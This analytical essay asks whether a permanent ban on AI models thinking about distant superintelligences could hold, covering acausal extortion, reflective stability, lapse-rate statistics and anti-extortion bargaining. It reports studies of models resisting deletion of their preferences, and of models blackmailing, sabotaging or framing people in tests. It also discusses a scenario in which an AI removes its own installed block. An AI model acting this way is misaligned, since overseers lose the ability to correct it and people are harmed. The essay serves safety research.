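Zahavy's argument is weakest where it moves from Einstein's account of his own thinking to what any thinker would need. Physicists before Einstein already knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, and in their theory this was a coincidence. A model that had read about this coincidence might look for a deeper reason without ever imagining a fall. Nobody has shown that this would work, but the argument does not rule it out.

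Later in 2026, frontier models solved open problems in mathematics. These results are better evidence that models can derive ideas than any unlearning experiment, because a model cannot recall a solution that nobody has found. In an unlearning experiment, a tester who removes KMP from a model can never be sure that it is all gone. The mathematical results also show how far the results on small models understate what the strongest systems can do.

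The solved problems make Zahavy's position harder to hold in its general form, but they do not refute it outright. He had already said that models were rapidly mastering formal proof. An open problem also comes with its question stated, whereas nobody had given Einstein a statement to prove, so solving one leaves open whether a model would ask an important new question by itself. Zahavy proposes physical simulation as a remedy only for the physical sciences, but he says that the leap itself is necessary in every field, including mathematics. If so, a proof that depended on a new concept would count directly against his claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of such leaps, while a long and clever combination of known techniques would not.

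### How hard is the thought about distant agents?

The thought "powerful agents elsewhere may have aims that concern me" is far easier to reach than relativity. Einstein needed about eight years and the help of a collaborator who knew the mathematics of curved spaces to work out general relativity, and a mistake about weak gravitational fields set him off course for two of those years. The thought about distant agents requires only the ideas of an agent, a place out of sight, and an aim. People have had it for thousands of years without any evidence. Many religions describe unseen beings who watch human conduct and make demands, and H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) opens with Martians who study the Earth and plan to take it. If a model were trained only on text from before 1900, its training data would probably already include some version of the thought.

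Relativity also had to be exact, because a slightly wrong equation predicts the wrong orbit for Mercury. But even a rough thought about a distant superintelligence would break a ban on modelling one. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the algorithms that came back after unlearning were mostly those with a simple core idea, and the idea of a distant superintelligence is also very simple.

An AI also wouldn't need the kind of leap that Zahavy describes, since ordinary questions, such as why we see no aliens, lead towards the idea. Reaching it is therefore more like solving a stated problem, which is what models have done best.

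The complete argument for acausal extortion is harder to work out because it has several more steps. But each step follows from familiar premises with no experiment and little mathematics, and Roko worked out a version of the argument in a blog post. A system that can solve open mathematical problems could presumably do the same if it had a reason to think about the subject.

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, but existing models could be used to test it. talkie's training text ends about 80 years before Roko's post, so unless there is another leak, it contains nothing about acausal extortion. The models that Tice and colleagues trained without most discussion of hostile AI might be better subjects, because their training data included modern text about nearly everything else. If a few neutral questions about prediction and bargaining led any of these models to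 the idea, that would be strong evidence that withholding it does not work. A model's failure to reach the idea would be much weaker evidence that withholding works, especially for talkie, which can barely write a one-line program.

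## Would a much more capable system keep such a ban on itself?

A much more capable system would probably keep the ban only if it had its own reasons to, and nobody has shown how to give it reasons that last. Models learn good behaviour better when they are taught the reasons for it than when they are given only rules, and in some tests more of that behaviour then survives later training. But explaining this ban to a system means telling it something about the agents it must not think about.

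### How far today's results carry over

In some respects the experiments are harsher than anything the ban would face. In many of them, an outsider tries to remove the avoidance, or someone retrains the model without checking whether the avoidance survives. Developers who installed a ban would want to preserve it. They could keep the parameters private, test the system after every update and repair any damage. The models in the retraining and unlearning experiments could not influence whether their avoidance survived, but a more capable system might help its developers, for instance by warning them that an update had weakened the ban.

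In other respects, the experiments are too easy a test. A stronger system reasons for longer, so it has more chances to reach the banned subject, and it needs fewer clues to get there. The strongest agents in the BLINDSPOT tests broke workplace rules least often, so capability does not always work against a rule. But those rules didn't require the agents to leave a gap in their understanding of the world, as this ban does.

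A stronger system could also examine its own design. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that any finite system that can direct changes to every part of itself without outside help must be able to produce its own complete source code. That code would include whatever implements the ban, so a system with full control of its design would also have access to that mechanism.

A system with access to its own parameters might still not understand them. Researchers have every parameter of the open models and still needed experiments to find the directions that control refusal. A capable system could presumably run similar experiments on a copy of itself. The proof doesn't apply to an AI that cannot modify itself, or to one that needs its developers to give it its own code.

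### Wanting to keep the ban

Arbital's condition for a lasting exclusion is reflective stability. According to the wiki entry *reflective stability*, an agent is reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can build a successor or rewrite its own code, it will only choose a design that thinks the same way in that regard. An AI that values only paperclips is reflectively stable in its values, because it expects an AI with other values to make fewer paperclips.

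An agent can approve of staying as it is and still approve of changing. The entry's example is a satisficer, an agent content with any outcome that is good enough. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it might also approve of building a maximiser, which always seeks the best outcome, because it expects the maximiser's results to be good enough too. Similarly, a system that merely tolerated a ban might pass it on to its successor, or might drop the ban because the successor would predict the world slightly better without it.

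There seem to be two ways to make the ban stable. The first is that the system could dislike modelling distant superintelligences for its own sake, as the paperclip AI likes paperclips. This dislike might be a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a property that a self-modifying AI would keep whichever way it was first set. Developers would then have to draw the ban's boundary correctly at the start, because the system would defend a badly drawn one just as firmly.

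Alternatively, the system could care about something else, such as human welfare, and believe that modelling these agents would put it at risk. That needs no strange new value, but the ban would last only as long as the belief. A system that grew confident it could ignore extortion would lose its reason to keep the ban. The system would also find it hard to check whether the belief was still true without thinking about these agents.

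Experiments on whether models preserve their own properties are recent and only loosely related to this question. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, starting from an empty one, and let them decide when to stop. Over 54 runs, all the models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these values stayed in the prompts even in a GPT-4o run extended to 101 rounds. The experiment measured only the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved. Each model's parameters also stayed the same throughout, so some stability was to be expected. And since the prompts started empty, no model had to decide whether to keep a limit set by someone else.

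Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, provide more relevant evidence. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, it referred to the model's parameters, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then presented each model with a maintainer's proposal to end one of these things permanently, and asked it to approve or reject the proposal.

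The models became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Models that identified with their preferences rejected having them replaced 24 percentage points more often, and models that identified with their parameters rejected having them deleted 45 points more often. For goals, the increase was only 8 points. Most versions also became more willing to give up what they did not identify with. When the models had control over a successor, they tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

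This suggests that developers could make a system protect a ban by training it to regard the ban as part of itself. A system that identified only with its model family might give up the ban more easily than before. One drawback is that a system that protects its preferences would also resist changes by its developers, who might later find that they had defined the ban wrongly. The models were choosing among written options in imagined scenarios, so it is uncertain how far the effect would extend to real decisions about a successor.

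### Would an unexplained block look like tampering?

Lorec, a user of Less Wrong, posted *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* in September 2024. The post imagines an AI slightly smarter than its creators, built for one limited task and given values that favour humans. It reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt an opponent whose delayed messages suggest that he may not be on Earth. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

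1. Even an AI with a limited task will come to think about distant superintelligences.
2. It differs too much from humans to take their nature on trust, so it has to check that the people instructing it are the real humans it values.
3. While checking, it notices that something stops it from thinking about distant superintelligences in relation to its values.
4. Its creators may have installed the block to protect it, but a distant superintelligence that had already taken control might have installed it to avoid discovery.
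5. Because it values the real humans, it must rule out the second possibility, so it removes the block.

After that, the AI decides for itself how to defend its reasoning, and the work on the ban has achieved nothing.

The first step is plausible because the idea of a distant agent is so simple, but the second is more doubtful. An AI that is trained on human writing and can question the people who train it might have good evidence about who they are without sharing their biology.

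The third and fourth steps conflict if the block works perfectly. The suspicion that a distant superintelligence installed the block is a thought about distant superintelligences and the AI's values, so an AI that could not have such thoughts could not form this suspicion. The argument therefore works only if the block is strong enough for the AI to notice but too weak to stop the AI from wondering who installed it. Most of the trained avoidance that researchers have studied is partial in this way, stopping some ways of reaching a subject and leaving others open.

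Whether the block is good evidence of tampering depends on how surprising it would be without any tampering. By Bayes' rule,

odds of tampering after finding the block = odds before × P(block | tampering) ÷ P(block | no tampering).

Suppose the AI starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it has been tampered with, and assumes that a tamperer would certainly install a block. If honest developers would install one only one time in 100, finding the block raises the odds to 1 to 10. If they would almost always install one, the odds stay at about 1 to 1,000. An AI that knew in advance that its makers install such blocks, and why, would therefore learn almost nothing about tampering from finding one.

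A tamperer could also forge the explanation, so the developers would need to authenticate it. A digital signature would show that the message came from someone who held their secret key, which should be enough against an intruder on Earth who lacked the key. It would not help against a simulator that controlled everything the AI observed, including the key. One commenter on the post conceded that if simulated copies of an AI outnumbered the original, the AI would be right to take that into account. The commenter thought its makers could only give it evidence that they had made it.

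Removing the block would not settle the matter either, because the AI would gain no new observations by thinking about simulators, though it might weigh its existing ones better. A distant extortionist would also have little reason to install such a block, because its threat works only on a target that models it. Lorec's suspicion makes sense only if the agent has already won and wants to hide. That agent could have won without sending any signal only if the AI had modeled it earlier, and the developers' records of the AI's reasoning might show whether that happened.

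The last step also leaves out other responses, such as reporting the strange block and waiting, which an AI trained to accept correction probably should do. In the post, the AI cannot be sure that the people it would report to are the real ones, but that uncertainty is also a reason not to make an irreversible change to its own defences.

Much of the argument therefore doesn't apply to a ban that is explained and authenticated, but a system could still have reasons to lift one. For example, it might accept that its developers installed the block in good faith and decide that they were mistaken. Lorec would rather make the AI good at resisting such agents by aligning its "logical immune system", but admits to having no idea how. Lorec also acknowledges that the post describes a single scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it.

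### Is the danger worth a ban?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the whole project in comments on two Arbital articles. Under *Modeling distant superintelligences*, he addressed the worry that an AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence that then breaks out. He thought this could matter only if speculating about aliens were a far more effective route to powerful AI than the developers' own work, which would mean that their progress was hopelessly slow. He also expected any system with that much computing power to be thinking about how to think. It would then need to judge accurately how robust its own reasoning is, a problem that developers have to solve anyway. He also argued that concerns that sound crazy to AI researchers need stronger support than others, because poorly supported ones make people dismiss the whole field.

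Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a different kind of system, a limited AI that may have a great deal of computing power its preferences keep it from using fully. If it models a smaller, hostile mind that has no such limits, that mind could exploit the unused power. He agreed that he would not lead with this danger when talking to sceptics.

Christiano's point about judging robustness also applies to extortion, although he did not mention it there. A system that knew when to distrust its own conclusions could notice that an argument about distant agents was leading it into danger, and stop. Yudkowsky's ban is for a system that may not yet have that ability. The two positions differ mainly on whether developers can teach such judgement before the system starts thinking about distant agents.

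The other article was about the behaviorist genie, an AI that may model minds only in approved ways. Christiano, whom Arbital names as the commenter, doubted that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness. He thought people would do so only if their group or world was very well coordinated and every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. He also doubted that the restriction would make safety much easier. If developers had more or less solved control but the system still became dangerous when it started thinking about people, he would consider that a "super scary bug" that would cause trouble in some other way.

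The objection about usefulness is much weaker against a ban that covers only distant superintelligences, since few tasks require modeling them. The objection about the bug is as strong as before. Arbital argues that the genie's limits could together make a safe design significantly easier, though most of the other safety problems would remain. That is a reasonable argument for adding the ban as an extra layer of protection, but a poor one for relying on it, because a system that one forbidden thought can corrupt is unsafe whenever the ban fails.

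The reader who commented on Lorec's post raised a more basic doubt about extortion, asking how an AI on Earth would know that a particular distant mind exists or what it wants. If the AI accepts that all possible minds exist somewhere, it must also accept that some rivals simulate just as many copies of it and make opposite demands. Lorec answered that the AI would infer the demand from hints, as people do with someone who will not speak plainly, and added that this usually ends so badly that nobody should try it. The reader replied that the original AI cannot receive hints from a mind with no causal contact with it, and that its copies cannot receive any either if their experiences are to match the original's.

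That exchange makes extortion seem less likely than the proposal for a ban assumes, but doesn't rule it out, because opposite demands cancel only if the AI considers them about equally likely. Lorec replied that arguments that we live in a simulation partly persuade many people and probably won't seem worthless to an AI. A system might act on a poor argument of this kind, which would be enough to cause harm even if no distant extortionist existed.

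### Training on rules and training on reasons

If a stable ban depends on the system's own reasons, it matters whether current models can learn from reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report experiments at Anthropic on models that sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional tests. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI had a similar opportunity to misbehave and did not take it. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

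They achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens of data about a different situation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The most effective version of the direct training took 85 million tokens. The improvement depended on the quality of the replies. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

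The benefits also lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model that had trained on documents about those principles. However, that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the earlier lessons. This result doesn't show what months of unrelated training would do.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, tested the effect of unrelated training more directly. They fine-tuned three base models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. For the harmful requests, the models learned either stock refusals or replies that explained what was wrong with that particular request. All the models then trained on another 10,000 ordinary examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on a standard test:

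| Model | Stock refusals: after safety training | After ordinary training | Specific explanations: after safety training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

The models that had learned explanations ended up safer in every case, by 16 to 19 percentage points, but they still gave harmful replies most of the time. Part of the advantage existed before the ordinary training began. Explanations clearly slowed the decline only in Llama. In Qwen, the explained refusals deteriorated slightly more than the stock ones, by 30 points compared with 26.

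Zhang and colleagues think stock refusals are fragile because the model learns them much as it would learn any fixed sentence. They measured how hard one training step on four harmful prompts would push on the model's output layer. The push was 58.6 for a stock refusal, 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence, 26.2 for a single explanation used for every request, and 7.3 for replies written for each request. The replies written for each request were also longer and closer to the model's usual way of writing, so the measurements don't show how much of the difference came from giving a reason.

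Other research gives mixed support. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) argues that training on bare refusals teaches superficial shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar attacks. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that models trained on explanations as well as answers did better on ordinary language tasks they had not trained on. But *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations sometimes made performance worse.

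A system can also learn to give reasons without being motivated by them. Kutasov and colleagues found a gap between what their models said Claude believes and what they said they themselves believe, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse in one of the fictional tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Modelling a distant agent is rather like playing a character, so a ban that a system attached to one character might stop applying when it modelled another.

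### Explaining a ban on thinking about someone

A model can read a full explanation of why it should not help with a burglary without being harmed, but a full explanation of this ban includes an outline of the threat. Training on thousands of varied explanations, which worked best for ordinary refusals, would make the system rehearse that outline thousands of times.

A brief explanation of the ban, such as "some agents gain power over those who model them," might still be safe because it specifies no particular agent or demand. But a very capable system could work out those details, and it would have an obvious reason to do so when deciding whether the ban was justified. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single explanation used for every case was less natural for the model than specific explanations. If less natural explanations also make a ban less durable, the safest explanation would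 be one of the weaker ones.

Developers could instead teach the principle through ordinary cases. Training on the advice dataset in *Teaching Claude Why* changed how a model behaved when it was tempted itself, although the examples were about other people's temptations. A system could similarly learn from human examples, without any mention of distant minds, why it is often wise not to reward blackmail and why one might refuse to hear a blackmailer's terms. No one appears to have published an experiment on this.

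Such training might make a system refuse to give in to threats without making it avoid thinking about the agents behind them. That could be the better result for extortion, since an agent gains nothing by threatening a target it can predict will not give in. Refusing threats would do less to prevent the other dangers on Yudkowsky's list, such as mindcrime.

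## How reliable would a permanent ban have to be?

A ban on ever thinking about distant superintelligences would have to be far more reliable than any trained avoidance that researchers have measured, because even a tiny chance of a lapse adds up over a system's working life. A policy of never rewarding threats could tolerate more lapses, although it guards against fewer dangers.

### Turning "never" into a number

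Suppose a system has the same probability p of a lapse on every task, and nothing that happens on one task affects another. It gets through one task cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n tasks cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one lapse = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a lapse rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one lapse over 10,000 tasks is about 63 percent. To keep that chance to 1 percent over a million tasks, the lapse rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

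In the BLINDSPOT tests of workplace agents, the safest model took a forbidden action in 2 percent of full-length runs. At that rate, a lapse becomes more likely than not by the 35th run. The comparison is harsh, because those runs pushed the model towards the forbidden action, while most ordinary tasks have nothing to do with distant superintelligences. It helps to split the rate in two:

p = (chance that a task raises the subject) × (chance of a lapse when it does).

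If the subject came up in only one task in a million, avoidance that failed 1 percent of the time would meet the target. But nobody knows how often the subject would come up for a very capable system, and Yudkowsky expected such a system to reach it unprompted.

A permanent ban also has to hold over an unlimited number of tasks. With any fixed lapse rate above zero, a lapse eventually becomes almost certain, so the rate would have to keep falling. If the chance of a lapse were 0.5 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance of a lapse would never exceed 1 percent. A system with the goal of keeping the ban might strengthen it in this way. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* makes the more pessimistic prediction that such exclusions will be only "metastable", meaning they hold until something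 disturbs them enough.

### How many clean trials would show it?

Surgeons face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple formula for this. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. After 100 operations without the complication, that limit is still about 3 percent.

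If N trials produce no lapses, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the lapse rate p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. If the true rate were higher, N trials would produce at least one lapse more than 95 percent of the time.

Showing that p is no more than 1 in 100 million would therefore take about 300 million clean trials. If the developer ran 10,000 copies at once, the test would take three weeks if each trial lasted a minute and 82 years if each lasted a day.

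A system that only just met the target would probably fail the test. If its true lapse rate were 1 in 100 million, it would have a 5 percent chance of completing 300 million trials without a lapse. To have about a three in four chance of passing, it would need a lapse rate ten times lower. After one lapse, the limit rises from about 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the developer would need roughly 470 million trials in total, with no further lapses, to show that the system met the target.

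Testing the two parts of the rate separately would take about a hundredth as many trials. About 3 million ordinary tasks that never raised the subject would put its frequency below one in a million, and 300 trials without a lapse on prompts that do raise it would put the lapse rate there below 1 percent. Multiplying the two limits gives the same 1 in 100 million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits makes the result more conservative, so the true rate might well be lower. The weak point is the 300 prompts, which would have to represent every way the subject can arise. Trained avoidance often fails on framings that its developers did not anticipate, and testers are most likely to leave out those same framings.

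A clean trial also means only that nobody detected a lapse. If the tester's detector missed nine lapses out of ten, the developer would need 3 billion trials instead of 300 million. For a ban on thinking, much of the evidence would come from the chain of thought, which Anthropic treats cautiously because it may not faithfully reflect its models' reasoning. Even one false alarm per million trials would leave people 300 suspected lapses to examine after 300 million trials.

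### When one task affects another

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule of three requires independent events and a constant probability. A system that behaves differently when it recognises a test breaks the second condition. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. They also studied whether the models could tell such tests from real use. If a model can, even 300 million trials without a failure may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

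Lapses aren't independent, because copies of a model share the same parameters, so a problem that makes one copy lapse will probably make the others lapse too. In an extreme case, training could have produced any of 10,000 equally likely versions of a system, one of which always lapses while the rest never do. The average lapse rate is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of any lapse over 10,000 tasks is also 1 in 10,000, whereas the formula gives 63 percent. The formula greatly overstates the risk of a first lapse here, but if one copy lapses, every copy will lapse on every task.

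Shared parameters also make repeated trials less informative. A tester might reach 300 million trials by running a million prompts 300 times each. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt, these trials provide evidence about only a million cases, enough to show only that the lapse rate is at most 3 in a million.

The formula can understate the risk for an agent that keeps notes, because the agent may leave a question half explored at the end of one task and return to it in the next. Suppose its chance of a lapse is 1 in 100 million on the first task and grows in proportion to the number of tasks it has done. A lapse then becomes more likely than not before the 12,000th task, whereas a constant rate would give a chance of about 0.01 percent over the same period. Tests on fresh copies would not detect this increase. Erasing the notes after each task would prevent it, but would make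 the agent much less useful for long projects. Reapplying unlearning would not solve the problem by itself, since it changes the parameters but not the notes.

### A lapse is not always a harm

These calculations count every lapse as a disaster, which is too strict for extortion. An AI that briefly wonders whether somebody is simulating it has not identified a particular agent or demand. It would have to model an agent well enough to know what that agent wants and whether it would carry out its threat before it became a proper target. The distant agent would prefer to be believed without using any resources, and an AI with a crude model cannot tell a real threat from an empty one, so the agent gains little by making the threat real.

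An AI that models an extortionist in detail can still refuse to comply. Suppose that 1 task in 10,000 produces a passing thought of an extortionist, that 1 in 1,000 of these thoughts grows into a detailed model, and that the AI gives in to 1 in 1,000 of the agents it models. The chance of compliance is then 1 in 10 billion per task, or about 1 in 10,000 over a million tasks. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them understates the risk if earlier failures weaken later safeguards and the rates don't account for it. For example, an AI that has dwelt on a threat long enough to model the agent behind it may be unusually inclined to take the threat seriously.

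For some other dangers on Yudkowsky's list, such as mindcrime, the detailed model is itself the harm, whether or not the AI ever obeyed anyone. "Never think about these agents" could therefore stand for at least four promises:

| Promise | Evidence it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never mention the agents | A search of everything the system writes to users | Some harmless questions go unanswered |
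| Never reason about them at length | Complete chains of thought, and reason to believe they are faithful | The system drops some legitimate questions, such as why no aliens are visible |
| Never model them in detail | A way to recognise a detailed model of a mind inside the system | The system may model other minds badly if the boundary is in the wrong place |
| Never act on their threats | The system's decisions when somebody threatens it | Somebody may carry out a threat that the system refused |

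A promise never to mention the agents is the easiest to check, but it gives no protection against extortion. If keeping it requires broad refusal training, that training also causes the over-refusal seen in today's models.

A promise never to reason at length about particular agents allows passing thoughts about them, so those thoughts need not be as rare as 1 in 100 million. A monitor could interrupt the chain of thought after a few sentences on the subject. But it would miss any reasoning the system doesn't write down, and a very capable system might work out a lot in a few sentences.

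The promise never to model particular agents in detail most directly addresses what makes thinking about them dangerous, and it covers simulated minds that could suffer or break out. It is also the hardest to test. Probes can detect a topic, but no accepted measure shows when a representation of a mind has become detailed enough to pose these risks.

The promise never to act on threats restricts the AI's decisions, which a tester can observe directly. The AI can still think about distant agents, so the promise protects against extortion but not the other dangers.

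### Making threats unprofitable

Refusing to act on threats is an alternative to ignorance, as long as the distant agent can predict that its threat will not pay.

Refusing every unfavourable demand would achieve this, but it would also prevent deals between parties who honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested a less strict rule. An agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. Suppose the agent considers 12 points for each side fair, and each gets 8 if talks fail. The agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14, because accepting would reward the other side for insisting. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side.

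Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, explains a later version, from Yudkowsky's fiction, which uses chance. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer's average is just under 6 × 5/6 = $5. Higher demands get lower odds:

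| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

The proposer can't do better than asking for $5. A responder who refused every unfair split would also remove the incentive to ask for more, but would earn nothing whenever a proposer did. *Probabilistic Negotiation* stresses that the refusals are not retaliation, because an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

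The same reasoning gives a limit for threats in general. Let F be what the threatener would get from a fair outcome, G what it gets if the target gives in, and C what it loses by carrying out the threat after a refusal. If the target gives in with probability q, threatening does not pay as long as

q × G − (1 − q) × C < F, which means q < (F + C) ÷ (G + C).

In the ultimatum game, C is zero and the limit is F ÷ G, or 5/6 for a demand of $6. Samin also works through a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. With F = 2, G = 5 and C = 100, the target can swerve 97 percent of the time and the other driver still gains nothing by refusing to swerve. Following the rule can therefore mean giving in nearly every time, with just enough crashes that the threat brings no gain on average.

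In pure extortion, by contrast, the fair outcome gives the extortionist nothing (F = 0), so the limit is C ÷ (G + C). If the extortionist would gain 99 times what it would lose by carrying out the threat, the target must give in less than 1 percent of the time. If the gain is a million times the loss, the limit is about one in a million. An AI following this rule would therefore almost never give in to a distant superintelligence that lost little by carrying out threats. When the target knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, as would usually be the case with a distant mind, Samin recommends refusing.

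This policy still works if the AI occasionally surrenders, because rare surrenders don't make threats worthwhile. To show that the AI meets the 1 percent limit, 300 refusals without a surrender would be enough, while the one-in-a-million limit would require about 3 million. The developer might still want a lower rate, since a single surrender would be terrible if the demand were to rewrite the AI's goals.

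Direct tests of this kind of judgement are at an early stage. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published an agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside researchers at a workshop stressed the value of testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes a first workflow for such tests. The tests look for reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, which is a related but separate problem from giving in to threats.

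### What counts as a threat?

An agent that refuses all threats needs to know which demands are threats. A bank that repossesses the house of someone who stops paying the mortgage is protecting its own interests, and would do so even if repossession had no effect on anyone's behaviour. Ignoring the bank would be foolish. Samin agrees that the bank's demand for payment is not a threat in the relevant sense.

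One reader of Samin's post argued that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, even though the boulder won't respond to the driver's decision, so an extortionist has an incentive to look like a boulder. Samin replied that a boulder is a threat only if somebody rolled it to influence drivers, and that the driver should respond differently to a natural one. This is sensible if the driver can learn where the boulder came from, but an AI reasoning about a mind it cannot observe would have to guess. The reader also asked whether anyone could derive these results from a formal decision theory, and another reader recalled Yudkowsky saying that this was an open problem.

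The rule is also weaker when the other side can try again. In Samin's example, a proposer who demands $9, succeeds about half the time, and otherwise settles for an even split averages about $7. An AI that reconsidered the same distant agent on every task, or in every copy, would give that agent many attempts. Its refusal would have to be a single decision that covered all of them.

### Commitment races

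The rule discourages threateners who adjust to it, but some may have already decided to make threats. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver can still swerve. If both drivers realize this, each hurries to throw away the wheel first, and they crash. In a commitment race, agents similarly rush to bind themselves before they have properly thought through the commitment. When agents predict one another, who counts as committing first depends less on time than on what each had worked out about the other when it committed.

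The agents need not be malicious. Two AIs might each resolve to punish bullies severely but have slightly different ideas of when a firm request becomes bullying. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and neither can back down.

Samin argues that threatening an agent who follows the rule never benefits the threatener. That is true if the threatener knows the target's policy. But a threatener who committed before learning it was betting on what targets in general would do, and that bet could be good on average even if it fails against this target. The target reasons the same way when it refuses to let the threatener's commitment dictate its policy, and the rule does not explain why the threatener should be the one to adapt. Potential victims could cooperate against extortionists, and equal splits are easier to agree on than lopsided ones. These are reasons to expect few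 threats, but they fall well short of a guarantee.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that both sides commit without looking at each other and make their punishments gradual. If each claims 51 percent of a pie, the punishments leave each with 47 percent. This small disagreement wastes 6 percent of the pie instead of starting a war, but a large one would waste much more.

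The post's writer later became less confident than its title suggests. The writer first lowered the chance that the solution worked to 75 percent, because each side has to settle its commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be influenced. Three days later, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw. A target might decide to give in only to agents that had committed before they could foresee this exception, since giving in to them avoids the harm and does not seem to encourage others. But if targets reason this way, agents again benefit from committing early and blindly, and the race resumes.

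Committing before looking also requires a ban on modelling other agents, but a temporary ban is much easier to achieve. If an AI had to avoid the subject for only 10,000 tasks while it settled how to respond to threats, a lapse rate of about 1 in a million would keep the total risk to 1 percent. Showing this would take 3 million clean trials instead of 300 million. However, the AI would be choosing its policy when it understood other agents least, and if it could not revise the policy later, a mistake might become permanent.
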